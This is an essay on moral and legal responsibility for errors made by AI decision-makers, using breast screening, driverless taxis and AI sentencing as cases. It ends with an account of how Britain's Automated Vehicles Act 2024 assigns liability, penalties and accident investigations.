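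Sparrow's main objection is that respect for our enemies in war requires that someone can be held responsible for killing them. Otherwise, he argues, we treat them "like vermin". Königs replies that how we show respect is a matter of convention. He argues that a government can show respect for the dead in other ways, such as with a monument, and that saving even one life matters more than sending the right message. He thinks the most powerful sign of respect for civilians is to do everything possible to avoid killing them, even if that requires autonomous weapons.

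Königs's reply seems even stronger in the hospital case. An army kills a soldier for its own purposes, while the hospital screened the woman for her benefit and used the method that gave her the best chance. Sparrow's objection would be stronger if the hospital had knowingly accepted more missed cancers to save money on radiologists. But then the disrespect would lie in the decision to put money before patients, and the managers who made that decision would be to blame.

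### Reasons to welcome a gap

Danaher argues in a 2022 paper that some responsibility gaps are good. He focuses on tragic choices, in which two moral duties conflict and any decision leaves one unmet. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients faces such a choice. She can persuade herself that it isn't tragic, pass it to someone else, or make it and live with the guilt. Danaher argues that passing it to a reliable machine can spare everyone the guilt, but only if people don't then look for a human to hold responsible.

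This argument doesn't apply well to the woman's death, because reading a mammogram means determining whether there is a tumour, which is not a tragic choice. Choosing the AI's threshold is closer to one, since a lower threshold finds more cancers but recalls more healthy women. But patients have the most reason to want someone to answer for this decision, because it determines how often the service will make each kind of mistake.

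Danaher considers a related objection, that algorithms make tragic choices harder to ignore because designers have to state the trade-offs precisely. He agrees that this can happen but replies that designers could leave the weighing of different values opaque, and that this may sometimes be better. In breast screening, opacity would be worse because it would hide from women a figure they need when deciding whether to attend. Danaher wants open discussion before anyone delegates a tragic choice, and he doesn't claim that every responsibility gap is welcome.

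In *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making*, Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023) offer a reason that does not depend on tragic choices. They imagine a government that can use either officials or an AI to decide who receives financial aid. Both make the same number and kinds of errors. They argue that the AI has one advantage, because it is bad for a person to be responsible for wrongdoing. An official who wrongs an applicant may lose her job or feel guilty, and her life goes worse in one respect even if nobody finds out.

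To support that last claim, they ask us to imagine a parent who hears that her daughter Anna and another girl, Dora, are in hospital after a fight. One of them attacked the other, who defended herself. They argue that the parent should hope Anna was not the attacker, even if nobody will ever learn the truth.

In the invented table, replacing the radiologists would spare up to 20 of them from having carelessly caused a death. It would spare the others only grief and unfair blame, because a careful radiologist who misses a tumour has done nothing wrong. The radiologists would also lose the credit for the lives they save. Munch and colleagues reply that avoiding wrongdoing can matter more than doing good. They say it seems better to judge two job applications correctly than to judge three correctly and reject a fourth out of racial prejudice, even if successes minus failures come to the same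 total. But this preference would be far less obvious if the fourth application were rejected through an honest mistake instead of prejudice.

Munch and colleagues claim only to have found one reason among others, and it is a weak one. If radiologists were more accurate than the AI, it would be perverse to use the AI and let more patients die to protect radiologists from guilt. Anyone who accepts this should be equally reluctant to let more patients die so that their families have someone to blame.

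### Blame and treating people as persons

The best reply to all these defences comes from P. F. Strawson's essay on free will, *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). Strawson argued that resentment, gratitude and forgiveness, which he called reactive attitudes, are our responses to the good will, ill will or indifference that others show us. He did not think of blame mainly as a tool for changing behaviour. We relate to one another as persons partly by being open to these responses. Without them, we see someone as a problem to be managed or treated, as we sometimes do when a person is severely deluded. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, argue that disagreement over responsibility gaps still depends on how much the reactive attitudes matter.

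On this view the husband has lost something, even if the AI was the safer reader. A radiologist who looks at a woman's image owes her attention, and can give or withhold it. If the radiologist is careless, the husband can resent her, and if she is sorry, he can forgive her. He can do neither with the AI, because it can't show anyone regard and so didn't disregard his wife. Vallor and Vierkant describe a related "vulnerability gap", in which people are vulnerable to what an AI does but the AI is not vulnerable to them.

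Strawson's account also explains why blame would be a mistake in this case. If someone steps on my hand, I stop resenting him when I learn that he was pushed, because he meant me no harm and was not indifferent to me. The husband likewise learns from the investigation that the engineers, testers and managers took care to protect patients like his wife. If he resented them, he would be misreading how they had treated her. He would have no better reason to resent a radiologist who had been made to sign the result in a hurry.

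He could, however, rightly resent a hospital that sent him a form letter or a manager who treated his anger as a public-relations problem, because both would show indifference. On Strawson's account, he has a strong claim on the people who are still there, who should meet him, listen, and tell him what they know. This is a claim to their regard after the death, and they can honor it whether a person or an AI read the image.

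Human attention during the reading may be valuable in itself, and a hospital could reasonably choose on that basis between two arrangements that are almost equally accurate. But when the difference is large, the patients who would die without the AI also have a claim to be treated as persons. It is hard to see how a hospital shows them more regard by giving them a reader more likely to miss their cancer.

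### Taking responsibility without fault

If the husband is owed an answer, somebody has to give it. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that plenty of people could. His reasoning about the lorry driver implies that anyone who caused a harm and had an obligation to guard against it is morally answerable for it, even if they were not at fault.

Kiener builds on an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If you have a reason to take your children to the beach today but can't, that reason becomes a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or at least apologising. Similarly, people whose precautions fail should acknowledge their part, explain what they did to prevent the harm, and assure the family that they took it seriously. Their answer can be short, and it averts blame if it shows that they took due care. David Shoemaker, by contrast, holds that the lorry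 driver isn't answerable, because the accident reflected no judgement of his.

In the woman's case, Kiener's two conditions could apply to engineers, testers, compliance officers and the managers who deployed the AI. He calls this an abundance of responsibility and recognises that it is hard to manage in practice. If 30 people are answerable, each can refer the husband to the next. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* also assigns responsibility to the people who design and use such systems, and warns that rejecting the technology would mean giving up its benefits. Sharing responsibility makes it less likely that everyone will deny having any, but the husband still needs to know which person to go to.

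When nobody is to blame for harm caused by an AI, someone could volunteer to take responsibility. In *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, Kiener asks whether saying so is enough, much as a patient's consent is enough to permit an operation. He defends a version in which the volunteer takes on a duty to answer, and rejects one in which a military commander accepts blame and punishment in advance.

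Before the AI reads its first image, the hospital's medical director could announce that she will answer for its results. The husband would then know whom to ask, and she would owe him an explanation that she might not have owed him otherwise. Her promise would do little good unless she can obtain the manufacturer's records, order changes and stop the system. But promising would not make her deserve punishment for an error that nobody could have foreseen.

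Some writers would go further and make senior managers liable to punishment for whatever their machines do, as commanders can be for what their troops do. In a 2016 paper, Danaher cites a Second World War case as a warning. The Allies executed the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for his troops' crimes in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he was allegedly unaware of the crimes. A manager who had agreed to such a rule beforehand could not claim to be surprised by her punishment, but she could still object that she had done nothing wrong. Danaher also fears that the rule would discourage companies from making machines that save lives.

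### Whether a doctor must own the outcome

Two American doctors, Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, think that some responsibility has to stay with the person who treats the patient. In a commentary in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, described in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they accept that AI can already match or beat doctors at some kinds of diagnosis. But they argue that, however accurate AI becomes, it can't take over the clinician's role of taking responsibility for the risk of acting under uncertainty and answering for the decision.

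Parsons and Rodman are right that an AI can't own an outcome, since it has nothing to lose. But the medical director could answer for the outcome afterwards, so its owner doesn't have to be a doctor who made the decision. Parsons and Rodman would probably not accept the director. In their view, a clinician owns a decision only if she thinks it through herself and has something to lose if it goes wrong, and the director never saw the woman's image. By the same standard, though, a radiologist who approves results without time to think about them doesn't own them either.

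They also claim that ownership affects the quality of decisions. A clinician who knows she will answer for the result, they write, weighs her options differently from a system with nothing to lose, and one who expects to see the patient again thinks about how to preserve their relationship. If this leads to better decisions, a fair comparison should show it, and the hospital should keep the clinician because she is more accurate. If the comparison shows that she makes the results worse, as it did in the woman's hospital, the benefit of ownership was too small to make up for her errors.

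Their argument is much stronger for treatment, which is their main subject. Suppose a frail patient has to choose between an operation that might cure her and a milder treatment that would let her stay at home. The best choice depends on which risks she is willing to take, and the textbook answer may be wrong for her. An AI can't simply be "more accurate" here, because there may be no correct answer apart from what she values. She need not give up any accuracy to have a doctor who helps her decide and will still be there if it goes badly. Reading a mammogram is different because the question has a correct answer, and a woman the AI recalls will still have doctors to discuss her treatment with.

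So neither Kiener's proposal nor the commentary justifies a less accurate reading. In the earlier invented example of a million decisions a year, requiring human sign-off led to 500 more serious harms than using the AI alone. Naming a director to answer for the AI's results would add no harms. She could truthfully tell the husband that nobody had been careless, and that she had approved the system and why. She would also have to tell him that a radiologist would probably have seen his wife's tumour, and that she would still choose the AI for the next patient.

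## Deciding how far a public preference should bind

The medical director may have good reasons for using the AI, but the public may still want a radiologist to answer for each result. Suppose people know what that would cost. In the earlier invented service, which makes a million decisions a year, they have read that human sign-off leads to 500 more serious harms than AI alone. They believe it, and 60% of them want sign-off anyway. A regulator might defer to them on any of four grounds:

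- People who don't get what they want are worse off, so frustrating their wish is itself a loss.
- People may make choices about their own lives, including bad ones.
- A democracy may set its own rules, even if experts would set different ones.
- We may owe it to people, as a matter of respect, to have a person judge them.

The 60% majority matters if the regulator is adding up losses or respecting a vote. It is irrelevant to a patient's freedom to choose for herself and to a defendant's right to a human judge. That right, if it exists, would hold even if 90% of the public preferred machines.

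### When a frustrated wish counts as a loss

Someone who judges policies by how well they satisfy people's preferences has to weigh the wish for a blameable human against the harm caused by satisfying it. Suppose each of the million decisions concerns a different patient, and only the 600,000 who want sign-off benefit from it. The 500 extra harms are worth accepting only if those patients would, on average, accept an added risk of about 1 in 1,200 to have a human sign off. A survey that gave respondents the error rates could test whether they would.

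Some preferences may deserve no weight. The economist John Harsanyi, who defended a utilitarianism based on preferences, counted only what people would want if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned carefully. He also excluded antisocial preferences, such as those from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He thought utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards others, so it can't require us to help anyone satisfy their ill will.

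In *Laundering preferences*, Goodin (2010) calls some preferences "so awfully perverse as to forfeit any right to our respect". "Laundering" means removing such preferences before adding up the rest. Without it, he points out, a utilitarian could not distinguish between the benefit a starving person gets from food and the benefit a sadist gets from being cruel.

The wish to punish someone for a missed cancer could pass or fail this filter, depending on the reason for it. Take the husband whose wife died after the AI cleared her mammogram, and suppose a radiologist had signed the result.

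- If the radiologist was careless, he may want the hospital to discipline her because he thinks she deserves it. That isn't malice, and the hospital should take his complaint seriously.
- If he wrongly believes she was careless, he would probably drop the demand once he knew the facts. Harsanyi's test of informed preference removes it.
- If he knows that nobody was careless and still wants someone to suffer, he wants to hurt an innocent person. Harsanyi's exclusion of ill will removes this wish too, although "antisocial" is a harsh word for a grieving man.

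A hospital therefore has no reason to keep a radiologist just so families can punish her for errors she couldn't have prevented. The husband's pain still matters, and the hospital should try to relieve it in other ways.

Harsanyi's list is too broad if it excludes all resentment, because the husband's resentment of a careless radiologist seems fair. Whoever applies the filter has to consider whether the resentment has a proper target. Laundering also gives regulators an excuse to discard any preference they dislike. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, thinks the deeper problem is treating preferences as the final measure of value. He asks why, on that view, we shouldn't feed a few Christians to the lions if enough Roman spectators would enjoy it. Laundering would remove the spectators' bloodlust, but Tasioulas would say that the Christians had a right to live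 regardless of how many people wanted to watch them die or why.

Preferences about other people's lives raise a further problem. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called these "external" preferences, and *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) discusses them, along with antisocial ones, as candidates for laundering, which means filtering out some preferences before counting the rest. If a woman wants a doctor to read everyone's mammograms and not just her own, counting that wish gives her a say in the care of women who would rather have the AI. Both medical conjoint experiments asked people about their own care, so neither shows how strongly people want a responsible human for everyone else.

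### Choosing for oneself and for other people

*An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) lists a desire for agency among the reasons people prefer humans to algorithms. Some people find their own way instead of using a navigation app, or pick their own shares instead of letting a program do it, because they value making the choice as well as the result.

A woman who knows that a doctor will miss more cancers than the AI may still choose the doctor. The hospital already lets her refuse screening altogether, which is more dangerous, so it would be odd to forbid the smaller risk. She bears most of that risk herself, but her family would share the loss if she died, and reading her scan takes time that a radiologist could spend on other patients. To protect those patients, the hospital could ask her to wait longer. It could also charge her, but then only women who could afford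 the fee could choose a doctor.

Voters who insist on human taxi drivers are in a different position, because much of the risk falls on other people. Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance. A city that kept driverless taxis out would leave that extra risk with pedestrians, including children and visitors, who can't vote there.

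A passenger who picks a human driver also puts pedestrians at risk, even though her choice looks as private as the patient's. But putting others at risk can't be a complete objection to collective rules. A city that sets a speed limit of 30 miles per hour instead of 20 also accepts some deaths, including those of people who opposed the higher limit, and we usually think the city may set that limit.

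### Whether voters' fears should bind regulators

Scholars of risk have argued for decades about how far regulators should follow public fears. Stephen Breyer, then a federal judge and later a US Supreme Court justice, argued in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993) that the public misjudges risks, Congress reacts with rigid laws, and agencies end up spending heavily on tiny dangers while neglecting larger ones. He proposed that a small group of experienced civil servants, partly protected from politics, set priorities across agencies. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that people overreact to vivid dangers and pay too little attention to how likely those dangers are. He wanted governments to respond to people's values but not to their factual mistakes.

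The psychologist Paul Slovic found that lay people often mean more by "risk" than experts do. When he and his colleagues asked people to estimate yearly deaths, their answers were somewhat like the experts'. When asked how risky something was, however, people also considered whether it was dreaded, unfamiliar or beyond their control, whether it could cause a catastrophe, and whether the danger was fairly shared. In a 2006 review of Sunstein's book, the legal scholar Dan Kahan, with Slovic and others, argued that people's fears also express their views about how society should be organised, so an expert who overrides a fear as irrational may be overriding a view of the good life. Sunstein replied that many of these fears rest on false beliefs, which culture helps to spread.

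Slovic's findings suggest why someone who judges the number of crashes correctly might still oppose driverless taxis. Passengers can't take the wheel, the technology is unfamiliar, and the company makes the profit while pedestrians bear some of the risk. But the regulator shouldn't count the same danger twice. If the estimate of injuries already includes the chance that a whole fleet fails, the regulator should give the public's fear of such a failure extra weight only to the extent that many injuries at once are worse than the same number spread over a year.

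Sunstein's later work with Gaffe explains resistance to algorithms by both mistakes and values. It identifies five main causes: a desire for agency, a moral or emotional reaction against judgement by algorithms, a belief that human experts have unique knowledge, ignorance of why algorithms perform well, and harsher reactions to an algorithm's errors than to a human's. Breyer's experts could correct the ignorance, and a hospital can test the belief in unique knowledge by comparing its radiologists with the AI. But the desire for agency isn't a factual error, so better statistics won't remove it.

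Harsher reactions to machine errors are harder to classify. A voter might reasonably hold a large company to a higher standard than an ordinary driver, but a pedestrian with a broken leg is no better off if the car that hit her had a human driver.

Sunstein and Gaffe say that rejecting a more accurate algorithm "appears to be a serious mistake". They say "appears" because there may be a good reason to favour a human in a particular case, and they accept that the costs and benefits of algorithms may go beyond accuracy. Sunstein and his critics therefore disagree less than the 2006 exchange suggests.

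We have supposed that the public knows it would give up some accuracy, which removes the main reason Breyer and Sunstein give for overruling it. Slovic and Kahan then have the stronger case, because informed voters may decide to accept less safety in return for something else they value. But Kahan and his colleagues recognised that if disputes about risk are really disputes about the good life, a majority that wins may be imposing its way of life on everyone else. A law that made a doctor read every mammogram would impose the majority's way of life on women who care more about accurate detection than about having a doctor do it.

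The public may not know how much accuracy it gives up by insisting on human decisions. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) describes how Flint, Michigan, stopped using a machine-learning tool that was very good at predicting which water pipes were defective. Under pressure from the community, the city went back to having people choose where to dig, and they found defective pipes far less often. Residents had reason to be distrustful because officials had earlier told them that their contaminated water was safe. Even so, the change meant more digging at homes with sound pipes while defective ones stayed in the ground elsewhere. Before deferring, the city could have published the success rates of both methods street by street and asked residents again.

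### The right to a human decision

A right to a human decision would protect people even when the majority did not care. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *From digital rights to international human rights* traces the idea to a 1978 French law that banned sole reliance on automated profiling for certain decisions about human conduct. The European Union's data protection law now includes a qualified right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects.

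In *AI Ethics with Aristotle*, Ober and Tasioulas (2024) propose a human right that could take different forms for different decisions. The law might ban an AI from making the decision, let people opt out in advance, or let them appeal to a human afterwards. They have in mind decisions that significantly affect someone's rights, duties or basic interests, such as those about prison, welfare benefits, university places and priority for medical treatment.

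They defend the right with three values, using a judge as their main example:

- **Explainability.** A litigant wants the reasons that actually produced the decision. Ober and Tasioulas mention a system that predicts the outcome of patent cases about as well as top lawyers, but does so partly from the names of the judge and litigants, which can't justify a ruling.
- **Accountability.** The officials who chose an AI judge would answer for that choice, but none of them would have considered this litigant's case.
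- **Solidarity.** A human judge who shows mercy can recognise that she might have done the same in the defendant's place. An AI could pass the same lenient sentence, but it would mean something different.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue, on grounds of democratic equality, that people who judge others should be open to judgement themselves. A juror who convicts a neighbour today could be the defendant next year. They suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) add that this reversibility makes mercy possible, and that nobody can automate mercy, even in principle.

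Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* that role-reversal serves further ends, which a society with AI judges might achieve in another way. For example, being subject to the law discourages judges from treating others more harshly than they would accept for themselves. An AI has no self-interest of that kind, but citizens could set its sentencing policy knowing that it would apply to them. This reply works only if role-reversal matters solely because it prevents unfair treatment. If being judged by a fellow citizen also matters in itself, no policy for an AI can replace it.

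### Huq's objections

Huq finds no general justification for a right to a human decision. He considers whether humans are more accurate, whether people need to take part and give their reasons, whether the state owes everyone an individual decision with reasons, and whether machine decisions harm society more widely. He concludes that these concerns are either mistaken or call for something other than an individual right.

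Huq's best example is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was wrongly flagged by an automated background check and refused housing assistance until a conscientious official looked into it. Her case seems to support letting everyone appeal to a human, but Huq replies that people whom the system had rightly refused, whom he calls "Elizabeth Taylors", would appeal too. A reviewer can't always tell them apart, and giving help to an Elizabeth may take it from someone in greater need. Huq would rather improve the system for everyone.

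Appeals reduce errors only if the reviewer is good enough at telling wrong decisions from right ones, as with the radiologist who reviews an AI. Even then, Huq is right that only some victims will appeal, and those with the least money or knowledge probably won't. But improving the system takes time, and Catherine Taylor needed somewhere to live in the meantime. An agency could correct her case and also use it to find the fault in the system.

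Huq also doubts that a human decision always respects people more. Someone who applies for benefits may have to describe her failings to a powerful stranger who gives her two minutes and dislikes her. She might find a machine less humiliating. He argues that mercy can't ground a right because nobody is entitled to it. That doesn't quite answer Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, because a defendant with no right to mercy may still have a claim to face someone who could show it.

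Huq's evidence on sentencing is more troubling for defenders of the right. In 2005 the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines, a simple formula for choosing sentences, advisory instead of binding. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, in some places almost doubling, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. Tasioulas could reply that some variation between judges is acceptable if there are several defensible ways to balance justice and mercy. But that wouldn't justify a judge giving Black defendants longer sentences than similar white defendants.

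Huq suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human decision. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes his proposal as a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

### Why the right is stronger for a sentence than for a scan

Huq nevertheless accepts that machines are unsuited to decisions with an ethical component. He would let them make predictions that judges use in bail and sentencing, but not decide what punishment someone deserves. He bases this limit on what machines could do in 2020. Language models can now write detailed arguments about what punishment would be just, although those arguments may not reflect how the model reached its answer. If the limit still holds, it has to depend on who is entitled to make the judgement as well as on who can make it competently.

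Tasioulas himself contrasts sentencing with cancer diagnosis. With cancer, he writes, accuracy may be all-important, and it may hardly matter whether a human or an AI makes the diagnosis. But he argues that using a robot judge would sacrifice reciprocity among citizens, even if its sentences were less biased than a human's.

One reason for the difference is that a tumour is either there or not, while there may be no single correct criminal sentence. But that can't be the only reason, because whether the defendant committed the crime is also a question of fact, and Brennan-Marquez and Henderson use the criminal jury as their main example. Convicting and sentencing someone also condemns her in the name of her fellow citizens and makes her answer for what she did, so she can reasonably expect to face people who would have to answer under the same law. Reading a mammogram doesn't accuse anyone.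 The radiologist could get breast cancer too and swap roles with her patient, but that doesn't affect what the image shows.

The public seems to see a similar difference. Most members of the British citizens' juries chose the most accurate system for diagnosing strokes, but few did so for criminal justice. *A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues, 2020) reports on workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States. Participants thought AI was good at mechanical tasks but largely incapable of subjective or morally complex judgement. They also valued "negotiability", a decision-maker's ability to go beyond the formal criteria when a case calls for it. The workshops were in late 2019, so people's opinions of what AI can do have probably changed, but they may still want room to negotiate.

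Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, extends the right to some medical decisions. She argues that someone who receives a life sentence, or is refused cover for a life-saving treatment, deserves a person who appreciates what is at stake for her and bears the moral weight of deciding, even if an AI reached the correct decision. Reading a scan is quite different from refusing treatment, because the reader reports what is there and doesn't decide what other people owe the patient. So a hospital could have good reason to keep humans in charge of allocating livers while letting an AI read mammograms, provided that a person told the patient any bad news.

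### Three rules and their awkward results

Suppose the AI is more accurate in all three cases below, meaning that using it leads to fewer deaths, but an informed majority still wants a human. A regulator could follow one of three rules.

| Rule | Diagnosis | Driverless taxis | Sentencing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defer | A doctor reads every scan | Every taxi has a human driver | A human judge decides |
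| Never defer when lives are lost | The AI reads every scan | No taxi has a human driver | The AI decides |
| Defer only if those who choose bear the cost, or no other form of accountability would do | The AI reads scans, except for women who choose a doctor | The city can't insist on human drivers | A human judge decides |

People who would always defer to the public may like all the answers in their row, but they can't rely on them. The Regulatory Review suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may eventually give way to demand for AI. Always deferring would then mean sending defendants to a machine judge against their will. It would also require a regulator to go along with a public that wanted to punish radiologists for blameless errors. Anyone who thinks a majority shouldn't be allowed to do these things doesn't believe in always deferring.

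Under the rule against deferring to public preference when lives are lost, a woman could not choose to have a doctor read her screening test if the doctor was slightly less accurate than the AI. Yet she may refuse screening altogether, or an operation that would save her life. The rule would also ban private motorists as well as taxi drivers once a safer driverless car was available to replace them. In the courts, Huq cites a study of domestic violence cases which estimated that using an algorithm to decide whom to release before trial could cut reoffending among those released from 20% to 10%. If some of the prevented offences were killings, the rule would require the algorithm to decide, however strong the defendant's claim to a human hearing.

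If its supporters reply that they meant only large numbers of deaths, they need to say how many deaths a human judge or a woman's freedom of choice is worth, and they are then weighing lives against other values like everybody else.

The conditional rule gives more plausible answers, but it also allows avoidable harm. Suppose 10,000 women choose a doctor who finds one fewer cancer per 1,000 women than the AI does. Ten of them will go home with a cancer the AI would have found. Even if the hospital suspected that some of the women never understood the figures, it would still have to let them choose.

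The rule works least well on the road. Applied strictly, it forbids almost every collective decision about risk, because someone who voted against the decision will bear some of the harm. It also forbids a passenger from choosing a human driver, and perhaps anyone from driving herself, since pedestrians share the danger. A supporter might relax the rule and let a city decide if most of those at risk had a fair say. A city whose pedestrians and cyclists knowingly voted for human drivers could then have them, and more children would be injured. A supporter who wants to protect private driving but not human taxis needs another argument, such as people's freedom to travel as they like, but taxi drivers could then ask why their jobs don't count too.

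If human judges are kept for sentencing, some of the harm falls on people whom released offenders later attack, not just on defendants and voters. Under the rule, the human judge stays only if no other form of accountability would do, which depends on whether Tasioulas or Ebrahimi Afrouzi is right about what a human judge is for. If Tasioulas is right and human judges' sentences lead to five more killings a year than an AI's would, supporters of the rule must be willing to tell the five victims' families that a defendant's claim to a human judge came first.

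Surveys can partly show whether people would accept another form of accountability. techUK (2026), a trade body for British technology companies, reports that 65% of people said clear procedures for appealing against AI decisions would make them more comfortable, and 61% said the same about understanding how AI systems decided about them. But people could feel more comfortable and still not be satisfied, and the figures don't separate minor decisions, such as parking fines, from serious ones, such as prison sentences. A regulator would learn more from the test described earlier, which offers people other remedies first and then asks who still wants a human to decide. In breast screening, the hospital could have a doctor read the scans of people who still wanted a human. In sentencing, even a small number of defendants who still wanted a human judge would matter, because any right to one wouldn't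 depend on how many others agreed with them.

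## Choosing who answers in law when no human makes each decision

When an AI decides each case alone, the law can still require someone to explain an error, correct its cause, pay compensation and face punishment. Different parties can fill these roles. *(How) Does Accountability Require Understanding ML Models?* argues that "who is to blame?" and "who owes compensation?" require different information, and that answering one doesn't settle the other. For example, an insurer can pay a widower without knowing why an AI missed his wife's tumour, but a court must know what an engineer did before it can fairly convict her.

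Lawmakers have several tools, which they can combine.

| Legal tool | Explanation | Compensation | Prevention | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence: whoever was careless pays | Often only through a lawsuit | Only if the victim proves carelessness | Encourages the precautions a court would expect | Separate criminal law, for serious fault |
| Strict liability: a chosen party pays, careless or not | Little | Good, if that party has money | Good, if that party can reduce the errors | None |
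| Compulsory insurance: an insurer stands behind the liable party | Little | Reliable | Depends on whether safer systems pay lower premiums | None |
| No-fault fund: a common pool pays | Little | Broad, often capped | Weak if everyone pays the same levy | None |
| Named manager: one person answers for an area of work | A known person to ask | None | Good, if she has real power | Only if she failed to do her job |

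No single tool supplies all four. Britain combines most of them for self-driving vehicles in the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*.

### Who answers under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

The transport secretary may authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone watching it, ready to step in. Authorised vehicles must be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is stricter than Waymo's comparison, which includes drunk and distracted drivers, but much less strict than the hundredfold improvement some survey respondents wanted.

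Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which would usually be the carmaker or the software developer. It has general responsibility for ensuring the vehicle keeps driving safely and legally. It must be of good repute, have enough money and be competent to do the job. A public register names the entity for each authorisation, so an injured pedestrian can find out which company is responsible for the car.

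Some authorised cars will have a person in the driving seat who could take control but isn't driving. The Act calls her the "user-in-charge" and gives her immunity from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. If the car runs a red light, she commits no offence. If she takes over just after the car has created a danger, she is still immune for what results from the car's action, unless her own driving falls below the standard of a careful and competent driver.

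Her immunity ends if the car prompts her to take over and she doesn't do so within a set period, which must be long enough for her to prepare. Even then, the car must deal safely with her failure to respond. She can also be prosecuted if she leaves the car parked illegally, tampers with the system to use it where it isn't authorised, or sets off in a car in an obviously dangerous state.

These rules go against the tendency, seen in the experiments on manual modes, to blame anyone who has an override. Under the Act, a person in the driving seat is not guilty simply because she could have taken the wheel.

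The immunity would not have protected Rafaela Vasquez, though, because Uber's car was a test vehicle that needed her to watch the road. The Act protects a user-in-charge, who may legally stop monitoring because the car is authorised to drive without being watched. It does not change the liability of test drivers.

If nobody is in charge inside the vehicle, as in a driverless taxi, a licensed operator must oversee the journey, detecting and responding to problems such as a car stopping on a level crossing or a passenger falling ill. The self-driving entity is responsible for how the car drives, and the operator is responsible for what happens when a journey goes wrong. One company could take on both roles.

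### Penalties and investigations

| What happened | Who may face a penalty | Most serious consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The car broke a traffic rule | The self-driving entity | A fine, an order to compensate road users, or loss of the authorisation |
| A company gave false safety information or withheld it | The company, the individual it nominated to answer for the information, and any senior manager who agreed to the offence | Up to 5 years in prison |
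| The missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of the kind of incident that then killed or seriously injured someone | Whoever committed the information offence | Up to 14 years in prison |
| The vehicle killed someone while it had neither a driver nor licensed oversight | Whoever used it or allowed its use | Life in prison |

To fine the self-driving entity for a traffic offence, the government has to show that the car did something that would have been an offence if a human had been driving. It doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. Ministers will set the maximum fine later, and may tie it to the company's turnover.

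The threat of prison mainly targets concealment. Under these rules, a company commits an offence if it hides test results showing that its software misjudges a cyclist's speed, but the engineer responsible for the software does not commit one just because it has that fault. The nominated individual is guilty too unless she proves she took all reasonable precautions to prevent the company's offence. She must agree to the role beforehand, which is fairer than picking someone after a crash, but she will need enough power inside the company to get the facts.

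The Act separates these penalties from the search for causes. Civil servants appointed as inspectors may demand data, search premises and interview witnesses before the police do. Their main purpose is to reduce future harm, and they cannot give an opinion on who is to blame, although others may be able to infer it from their findings. People may speak more openly to inspectors who aren't trying to convict them. The UK government compares this system to existing aviation and rail accident investigations.

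The UK transport secretary authorises automated vehicles, decides on penalties and appoints the inspectors. The government's *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme* describes these planned investigators as independent, but an inspector who finds that the government should never have authorised a car would be criticising the minister who appointed her. The Act also leaves publication of her report to later regulations, so a victim can't count on an explanation unless those regulations guarantee one.

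### What is in force in late 2026

Most of this system isn't operating yet. The government can't authorise any vehicle until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles and the statement takes effect. It consulted on a draft from June to September 2026 and plans to put a final version to Parliament in 2027 (Lightwood, 2026, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*). The law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*).

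One part came into force early, and since 15 May 2026 companies have been able to apply for permits to carry passengers in trials with or without a safety driver. London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) explains that the government grants these permits but needs the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority, for services there. The permits don't give anyone the user-in-charge's immunity, because that requires an authorised vehicle.

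London's first self-driving taxi service, run by Uber and the British company Wayve, didn't use this route. It began carrying paying passengers on 3 September in cars licensed as ordinary private hire vehicles. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reports that a licensed driver must therefore sit ready to intervene and remains legally responsible throughout the journey. That puts the driver in much the same position as Vasquez. These arrangements were still in place on 1 November, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026).

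### One crash followed through the law

Suppose the whole system is running by 2028. In London, an authorised taxi with no one in charge turns left across a cyclist and breaks her pelvis. The taxi's insurer, its developer, its operator and the government each have a role in the response.

1. **Establishing who was driving.** The car's records show that it was driving itself. The government expects insurers to need time-stamped data of this kind, as a ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament (2025) explains.
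2. **Paying the cyclist.** Under a separate British law from 2018, the insurer of a self-driving vehicle pays the victim without her having to prove that anyone was careless. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The payment may be smaller if the cyclist was partly at fault, for instance because she had no lights.
3. **Finding the cause.** An inspector obtains the sensor data and discovers that the software mistook the cyclist's light for a reflection in a puddle.
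4. **Correcting the fleet.** A careful human driver would have seen her, so the government concludes that the car committed a traffic offence. It orders the developer to correct the software and fines it. If the fault is dangerous enough, it can suspend the authorisation for every car of that type.
5. **Checking the operator.** The operator's staff took six minutes to notice that the taxi had hit someone. The government can fine the operator if this broke the conditions of its licence.
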